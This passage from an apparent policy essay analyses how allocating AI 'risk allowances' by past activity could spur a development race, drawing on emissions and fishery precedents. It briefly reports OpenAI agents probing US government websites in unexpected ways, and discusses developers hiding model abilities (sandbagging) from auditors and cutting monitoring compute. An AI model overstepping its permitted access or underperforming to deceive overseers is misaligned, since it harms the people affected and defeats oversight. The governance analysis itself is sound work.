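Fudenberg and Koh don't consider risk allowances, but their condition suggests that a history-based allocation would make firms' restraint harder to sustain. With a fixed budget, one firm's larger share comes from the other, so α and β would rise by similar amounts. Because the difference between them would barely change, the firms would still do better by pacing together, but each would gain more than before by pulling ahead alone. Secrecy makes this worse because, as Fudenberg and Koh find, a firm can build a larger lead before anyone responds if rivals can't see its new capabilities until it deploys them.

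A shortage of staff may also limit developers less than it used to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because AI was doing research work. Davidson takes this as evidence that limited computing power had not yet prevented additional AI researchers from speeding up progress, though he thinks it still could later (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). These AI researchers run on chips, so a developer that wants more of them must buy more chips or take them from another use.

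### What developers could still change

A developer that can't get more chips can still decide when to release a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its Astra model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It said it would expand testing before any release and slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards. If allowances depended on models released by a certain date, a company in OpenAI's position would have a reason to finish those tests sooner or interpret their results more favourably.

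A developer could also move computing power from safety to capability research, which can raise risk a lot even when it hardly speeds up development. In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that safety receives. Suppose the labs cut that share from 5 to 1.25 percent and used the difference for capability research. Safety knowledge would build up at three-quarters of its former rate. Takeoff would end only about 12 days sooner, but the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 to about 86 percent. These figures assume that the cut lasts throughout, and a cut limited to a 12-month baseline period would do less harm.

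Safeguards use computing power too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A developer could recover some of that computing power by monitoring less. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model centres on this choice between speed and safety, so competition can still raise the risk in it even though the supply of chips is fixed.

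New developers could also enter the race. A rule that divides allowances by past activity gives nothing to a company or government with no record, so some might start a frontier programme just to have a claim. In Gan's model, new entrants would probably make existing developers less cautious. With two labs, each devotes 11 percent of its computing power to research and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. The figures rise to 50 and 75 percent with three labs, and to 95 and 81 percent with four.

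Those figures assume that adding a lab doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given research share. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, existing labs may do less research as others enter, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, which covered up to five labs.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that entry has the opposite effect on recklessness. In that model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Most of the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional ones make the group less reckless. Players choose how much of the activity to do, whereas firms in the 2026 model choose how to divide their resources between speed and safety. Economists therefore don't agree on how existing developers would respond to entry.

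An entrant's motive also matters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can reduce risk in some circumstances, and UChicago Harris reports that it could encourage private developers to be more careful. But a government that entered to secure a larger allowance would have a reason to build up whatever activity the rule counted, which might leave fewer resources for safety.

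The danger of extra training depends partly on when it happens. Three-quarters of the danger in Gan's baseline comes in the second half of the capability scale, which the labs cross in the last three months of takeoff. Extra training well before then might cause little danger at first, but it would leave less time for safety research. In the model, each month of that research lowers the remaining danger by about 8 percent.

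### What developers did in 2026

In July 2026, an open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing frontier AI. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, according to Fudenberg and Koh. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the idea.

Neither call told developers that past activity would earn them a larger share. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Amodei's three proposals as outside evaluators inside each company, a regulatory regime for developers in democracies, and coordination with China. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, and Gan's model predicts that it won't slow the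 race. Developers who expected stricter rules after these events had a reason to front-load, but there was no announced share for them to compete for.

The most visible changes were slowdowns. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards models for successful behaviour) on its latest models meant for release. In August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face security incident, Astra's possible hacking abilities and rapid progress in its own research.

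In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites in unexpected ways. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI said it would not resume until it was confident in additional safeguards and that it expected to need more pauses, the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad reported in *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

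A company that expected its 2026 training to determine a later allowance would have had a reason to avoid these pauses, so they are weak evidence against a baseline race being under way. But security problems could have outweighed the value of a larger record, and OpenAI continued smaller-scale training during its first slowdown. Without figures for total computing power, nobody outside the companies can tell whether their activity fell or just moved to other projects.

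Other evidence from 2026 shows faster progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's published data on 13 models in METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

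That change came five months before the July letter, so the letter can't have caused it. The analysis uses release dates, and work on a model released in February must have started even earlier. LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. AI's growing role in research could also have contributed. Either could explain the acceleration without developers expecting a rule.

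To isolate an anticipation effect, a researcher would need to compare activity that would count towards a share with similar activity that wouldn't, before and after an announcement. The 2026 calls for a slowdown don't allow this comparison because they didn't specify what activity would be measured. They also reached all the leading developers at about the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group.

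Newly published loss data could help with a future announcement. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's loss figures as a possible basis for shared safety standards, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds with Anthropic's. But these figures leave out the effects of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A race to do more reinforcement learning might therefore not appear in the published loss figures.

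Evaluators with access to a company can see more, but they can't always publish what they see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers.

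## Ways to allocate without rewarding a race

A regulator can remove the incentive to race for a higher baseline by counting only activity that has already happened, or by ignoring past activity altogether. It can also give developers smaller allowances the more past activity they have. Most of these remedies still leave developers with a reason to do more before the limit takes effect, because a limit is coming however the regulator divides it.

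### Look-back dates

The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, too late for any country to qualify by rushing a test. India tested a device in 1974 and has never qualified. The "NPT for AI" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) has no such cutoff date. It would make access to the newest chips depend on taking part in a regulatory scheme, which a country can still do.

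Costello and Grainger doubt that look-back dates will keep working, because they think it is nearly impossible to find an unregulated resource whose users have no idea that a market might come. A look-back date also requires someone to have measured each firm's past activity.

Developers have known for years that governments might regulate training compute. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a proposal for tradable computing allowances, notes that US and EU rules already used counts of computing operations in 2023 and 2024. But those rules didn't divide anything up, so few developers can have expected their training compute to earn them a share. In the earlier example, a 2 percent chance of grandfathering raises the firm's activity only from 10 to 10.07. A look-back period therefore doesn't have to predate all suspicion that activity would earn a share. The objection that developers anticipated an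 allocation is much stronger for the months after the pacing letter of July 2026.

A more serious problem is that old records go out of date quickly. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the industry had one sixty-fourth of today's computing power three years ago. A 2022 baseline would give nothing to xAI, which started in 2023. Every company that has grown since the look-back date would have a reason to lobby for a later date.

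Training compute is easier to measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), it is already possible, or soon will be, to check how much computing power a developer has and how the developer splits it between training and serving customers. Checking the split for past years would be harder because it depends on how the company labelled its jobs at the time. The California report warns that training compute predicts risk poorly, partly because it doesn't reflect how widely people use a model.

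Both objections are nearly decisive for assessed risk. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), for example, proposes a score that multiplies a model's effective training compute by its autonomy and its reach, with autonomy and reach each measured from 0 to 1 relative to the industry's leading system. A model with 100 units of compute, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5 scores 40. If a rival then deploys a model twice as widely as the previous leader, the first model's reach falls to 0.25 and its score to 20, although the model itself hasn't changed. To reconstruct old scores, a regulator would need to know what tools and users every major model had on the chosen date.

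A look-back date wouldn't stop companies from gaming the assessments either. A company can't change how many chips it used in 2025, but assessors working in 2028 would rely on evidence the company chose to keep and hand over.

### Long averaging periods

Averaging over more years makes each year count for less, but it also gives developers more years to race. In the example of the firm that starts at 10, a one-year baseline raises activity to 11.8. With a six-year average, each extra unit earns a sixth as much, so the firm chooses 10.3. If all six years are still to come, it does this six times, and the total extra activity is still 1.8 (ignoring discounting), though the slower race may be safer. If five of the six years are already over, the extra activity falls to 0.3.

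Fast growth undermines even a multi-year average. When computing power quadruples every year, the last year of a six-year period accounts for 75 percent of the total, so a simple average mostly measures that year. A regulator could instead average each developer's yearly share of the industry's computing power, which would give every year equal weight. A company that entered in the fifth year could then get no more than a third of the budget, however large it had become.

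The regulator would also need comparable records for the whole period. If auditors began checking training logs in 2027, they wouldn't have six complete years of records until the end of 2032.

### Benchmarks per unit of useful output

Under a benchmark, a company's allowance is its output multiplied by a standard rate of emissions per unit. Suppose the standard is 1 and two steelmakers each produce 100 tonnes, one emitting 0.8 units per tonne and the other 1.2. Both receive 100 allowances. The cleaner company sells 20 and the dirtier one buys 20, so a company doesn't lose out by cleaning up early. Costello and Grainger cite simulations of European emissions trading by Neuhoff and colleagues, who argue that a uniform benchmark creates the fewest distortions for both established firms and newcomers.

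Companies still have a reason to produce more, but governments sometimes accept this to win support. Sweden has charged firms for nitrogen oxide emissions since 1992 and refunds the money according to their output so that industry will accept the charge (Meunier, Montero and Ponssard, 2016).

The choice of output matters even more for AI. *AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes limiting the electricity that companies use to serve customers, but not the electricity they use for training. Output would be measured in computing operations, and the benchmark in watts per operation. The paper proves that companies would compute less under this scheme. In one version of its model, where computing costs 1 per unit and an allowance costs 0.5, a company computes 18 percent less than it would without the scheme.

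But the proof holds each company's allowance fixed, while the paper's formula increases the allowance with output. A company at the benchmark would receive one more allowance for each one it used. The allowance price would then cancel out, and the reduction would disappear. If the regulator used average output over two years, the company would receive the extra allowances later, which would weaken this effect but not remove it.

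A regulator could set a benchmark for risk by counting the tasks that customers pay for and allowing a standard amount of risk per task. Developers would then race to serve more customers, which is probably safer than racing to train stronger models. They could also split one task into many small ones to raise their count. A larger problem is that much of the danger may come before a developer sells anything, when it has no output to count. Benchmarks also don't fix total risk, so if output doubled, the regulator would have to halve everyone's rate to stay within the budget. Developers would then be competing for shares of the budget again, this time by raising output.

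### Auctions

An auction removes the baseline race, but it doesn't prevent front-loading. It needs no historical records, though the regulator must be able to check from the first day that each company stays within what it bought.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", which would cap the production of computing hardware and robots and sell tradable permits to the highest bidders. It argues that selling permits before companies build makes the charge harder to evade than a tax on what they already own. But a permit to build doesn't cover existing chips, so companies would have a strong reason to stock up before the cap takes effect. The regulator could reduce that incentive by also requiring permits to run chips.

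In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes permits for the computing power used in high-stakes training runs. The number of permits required would be the computing power used times a multiplier, which would be lower for developers with better safeguards. For a run of 100 units, a developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would need 80 permits, while a careless rival with a multiplier of 1.5 would need 150. Christoph acknowledges that computing power is not the same as harm and that developers might split workloads to stay below the threshold.

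Auctioning risk allowances would give safer companies an advantage. A company that can do the same research at half the risk gets twice as much research from each allowance, so it can afford to bid more. But companies would also bid to keep allowances away from their rivals, and the richest might buy nearly all of them. Limiting how much one company can buy would help.

Auctions are also unpopular with the firms that have to pay. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, firms may boycott them.

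### Shares unrelated to history

Equal shares remove the reason to build up a record, but they reward companies for existing. Costello and Grainger show that a larger fixed allocation always attracts more small firms. They consider this a minor problem because firms with low productivity pollute little. Extra entry would matter more for AI, because each entrant would take part of a fixed budget. The regulator would also need records of who owns each developer, because a company could gain by splitting, as it could under the equal risk cap.

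*AI Cap-and-Trade* argues against equal allowances because a company with hundreds of millions of users, such as OpenAI, might have to turn customers away if it got the same allowance as a small one, such as Harvey AI. This is a reasonable objection to equal limits on serving customers, but a weaker one to equal limits on developing dangerous models, since a company can keep serving its users with the models it has.

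Governments could divide a global budget by population, which no developer can inflate. The US would then get about 4 percent and China about 17 percent. The US has most of the world's AI computing power and would almost certainly refuse.

### Rules that bind from the day of announcement

A rule that takes effect as soon as it is announced leaves developers no time to race after the announcement. A temporary limit, such as the pause the AI Futures Project would start with, could hold activity down while officials worked out a permanent allocation. Developers could still act on rumours, as the buyers of Samsung's memory did.

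Officials would need to know which training runs were under way on the first day. The AI Futures Project suggests that, if penalties were harsh enough, interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them might suffice to check how companies used their computing power.

If the government temporarily limited each company to the training compute it used last month, it would be grandfathering with a baseline of one month. A complete pause on frontier training avoids this because the limit is zero for everyone. The pause could still set off a race if developers expected their later shares to depend on their activity during it, such as the number of customers they served.

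### Credit for early restraint

A regulator could promise AI developers credit for restraint in advance, unlike Germany, which credited emission cuts after companies had made them. One of IFP's criteria for AI policy is that it should not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries. But restraint is hard to measure. If a developer earns credit for training less than it had planned, it can announce an enormous training run and then cancel it to get the credit.

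Costello and Grainger describe the same temptation for sellers of carbon offsets and cite a study by Van Benthem and Kerr, who found that setting baselines at a larger scale reduces overpayment and makes the wrong projects less likely to enroll. For AI, this suggests measuring a company's total training compute, because a company that pauses one model can move the chips to another. The regulator could give a company a fixed credit for each month its audited total stays below a published level. That level would have to be the same for every company, or each would want a high one. A company short of money or chips would still earn credit for restraint it hadn't chosen, which would reduce everyone else's allowances.

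*AI Cap-and-Trade* mentions another option, a deposit that the government returns with interest if a model causes no safety problems within a set period. This requires records of incidents rather than plans. But the deposit is a poor test of catastrophic risk, because a developer that runs a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every month has an 89 percent chance of getting through a year without one and collecting its refund.

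### Reverse grandfathering

Reverse grandfathering starts each firm with a fixed amount and deducts something for every unit of past activity. In the formula F + θe, θ is negative. Costello and Grainger show that the right deduction can make firms behave before the market opens as though it already existed. If τ* is the price of a right in a market with the best possible cap, their Proposition 2 sets

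θ = −τ*/(δω).

A firm chooses its activity so that π′(e) = −δωθ. With this θ, the right-hand side equals τ*, so the firm expands only while another unit of activity adds at least τ* to its profit, as it would in the market. Dividing τ* by δω makes the deduction large enough to offset the firm's impatience and its doubt that the market will ever open.

Suppose three firms have marginal profits of 6 − e, 10 − e and 14 − e, with τ* = 3, δ = 0.9, ω = 0.5 and a fixed amount of 60. The deduction is 3/0.45, or about 6.67 per unit.

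| | Small firm | Middle firm | Large firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activity with no expected rule | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Activity if it responds to the deduction | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Free allocation at that activity | 40 | 13.3 | −13.3 |
| Fixed amount needed for it to accept | 30 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| What it does | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses and stays at 14 |

A firm can refuse the free allocation and buy all its rights in the market instead. The large firm does so because accepting would mean cutting back now and owing money later. A firm may refuse even a positive allocation. With a fixed amount of 50, the middle firm would be entitled to 3.3, but that wouldn't make up for the profit it would have to give up to qualify.

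Proposition 3 generalises this. Every firm accepts its free allocation under ordinary grandfathering, but under reverse grandfathering, sufficiently productive firms refuse it and behave as if no rule were coming, while the rest accept. If any firm refuses when θ = −τ*/(δω), no allocation rule can bring pre-market activity to the ideal level. In the example, total activity falls from 30 to 24, whereas it would fall to 21 if every firm accepted.

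Refusal makes a large difference in the simulation of high-seas fishing. The price of a right is $594 a tonne, so the deduction under Proposition 2 is $660 a tonne. With no fixed amount, all 4,898 firms refuse, and the outcome is the same as with no rule. With a fixed amount of $450,000 per firm, about 60 percent accept. The best version that costs the government nothing overall has a smaller deduction, $300 a tonne, and a fixed amount of $809,000.

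With that version, the fish stock before the market opens is 38 million tonnes, compared with 32 million when firms expect no rule, and the firms' combined yearly profit is $4.1 billion, compared with $3.6 billion. (Grandfathering cut both by about half.) The stock is still 25 percent lower than if the market could start immediately, and profit is 14 percent lower.

The simulation probably understates the problem of entry. Only the 4,898 firms already in the data can take part, and each is assumed to fish if it can earn at least $10,000. A promise of $809,000 for having a modest record would attract many more firms than those in the data. A regulator offering fixed AI allowances would need a closed list of recipients, and developers would race to get on it before it closed.

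The right deduction also depends on how likely firms think the market is to open. If they saw only a 10 percent chance, the deduction in the three-firm example would have to be 33.3 per unit, and the middle firm would need a fixed amount of at least 283 to accept, although the rights to all the activity in the market are worth only 63. When firms have serious doubts, a steep deduction won't work unless the government is willing to pay them to accept it. Firms may also disagree about the odds, and then no single deduction is right for all of them.

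### Refusal and hidden activity in an AI scheme

A firm in the model can refuse its free allocation because it can buy rights elsewhere. If risk allowances were compulsory and nobody could trade them, a developer without one would have to stop frontier work. The regulator couldn't give a company less than zero, so the large firm in the example would get nothing unless it cut its activity from 14 to below 9. It would have a much stronger reason to cut than in the model, provided it believed the rule would last.

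A developer could respond to reverse grandfathering by continuing to expand and fighting the rule. In Costello and Grainger's simulation, 81 percent of fishing firms prefer reverse grandfathering to no regulation. The other 19 percent are the most productive, and Costello and Grainger warn that these firms might have enough political power to block it. In AI, the companies with the most to lose would include the best-known developers. A country can also avoid a treaty's compulsory allowances by not joining the treaty.

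A regulator could make refusal less attractive by giving larger fixed amounts to firms that were already large before anyone expected the rule, and deducting only for later activity. In the three-firm example, fixed amounts of 31, 57 and 84 would persuade every firm to accept. After deductions, the firms would receive allocations worth 32 in total, about half the value of all the rights. The regulator would again need a look-back date and reliable old records, but it would not penalise developers for work they did before they knew of the rule.

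Reverse grandfathering would also give developers a reason to hide activity. A company could train through an affiliate, use unregistered chips abroad or label training as customer service. Hidden activity is harder to police than exaggerated activity, because a company that claims extra activity has to produce records an auditor can check, while an auditor looking for hidden training has to find records the company hasn't produced. The search is easier because only a few companies have enough computing power for frontier training, as the United Nations notes.

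Deducting for assessed risk instead of training compute would reward developers for adding safeguards, but companies might make their models look weaker than they are. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on AI research tasks to see whether hidden abilities appear, and by having AI systems check the company's research for signs that it had taught its models to underperform.

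### Whether developers would believe the promise

All these remedies work only if developers believe the government will keep its word. A look-back date is especially fragile because the pressure to move it grows as companies expand. Suppose the firm that starts at 10 sees a 50 percent chance of an allocation and is told that recent activity won't count. If it fully believes this, it stays at 10. If it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the government will count it anyway, it expands to 10.45. If it were sure the activity would count, it would expand to 11.8.

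Doubt about the date can also spread among developers. When one developer expands because it expects the government not to enforce the date, enforcement becomes harder, which gives the others a reason to expand too. Alaska's control date for sablefish failed in roughly this way.

*Trading for the Future* (Harstad and Eskeland, 2010) studies a government that can't commit to leaving a permit market alone. Firms expect it to give more permits later to those that appear to need them, so they buy extra now to look needy. This pushes the price above the cost of cutting pollution, and the market becomes inefficient. If pollution is very harmful and the government intervenes often, non-tradable permits work better.

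An earlier version, *Trading for the Future* (2007), adds that a ban on trade is more likely to be better when firms are similar and permits are valuable. It concludes that governments shouldn't use tradable permits for important environmental problems unless they can commit not to intervene. Risk allowances seem to fit these conditions, because they would be very valuable and regulators would probably revise them often as they learned more about the dangers.

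A ban on trade would stop developers from signalling need by buying allowances, but they could still signal it by using their whole allowance every month, or by signing contracts for chips that they could use only with a larger allowance. A cautious company that left half its allowance unused would seem not to need the rest. To avoid penalising that company, the regulator would have to promise that unused allowances would never reduce a later share, and developers would have to believe that promise too.

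Developers would have some reason not to count on a reward for holding back. Companies in the UK could appeal for more carbon allowances, and research by Rode, cited by Costello and Grainger, found that firms with financial ties to members of the House of Commons obtained larger relative shares on average. An AI bill can also fail after a legislature approves it. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which defined frontier models by their training compute. If a similar bill had promised a reward for restraint, developers that held back would have received nothing after a veto.

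A government can make a date more credible by issuing the allowances as soon as it announces the date, even if the limit starts later. Recipients would then lose from any change that favoured companies that had expanded after the announcement. Alaska's final cutoff probably survived because thousands of boat owners would have lost if it moved. Recipients would also resist a later cut in the total risk budget, so each allowance should be a percentage of that budget, like a fishing quota, rather than a fixed amount of risk.
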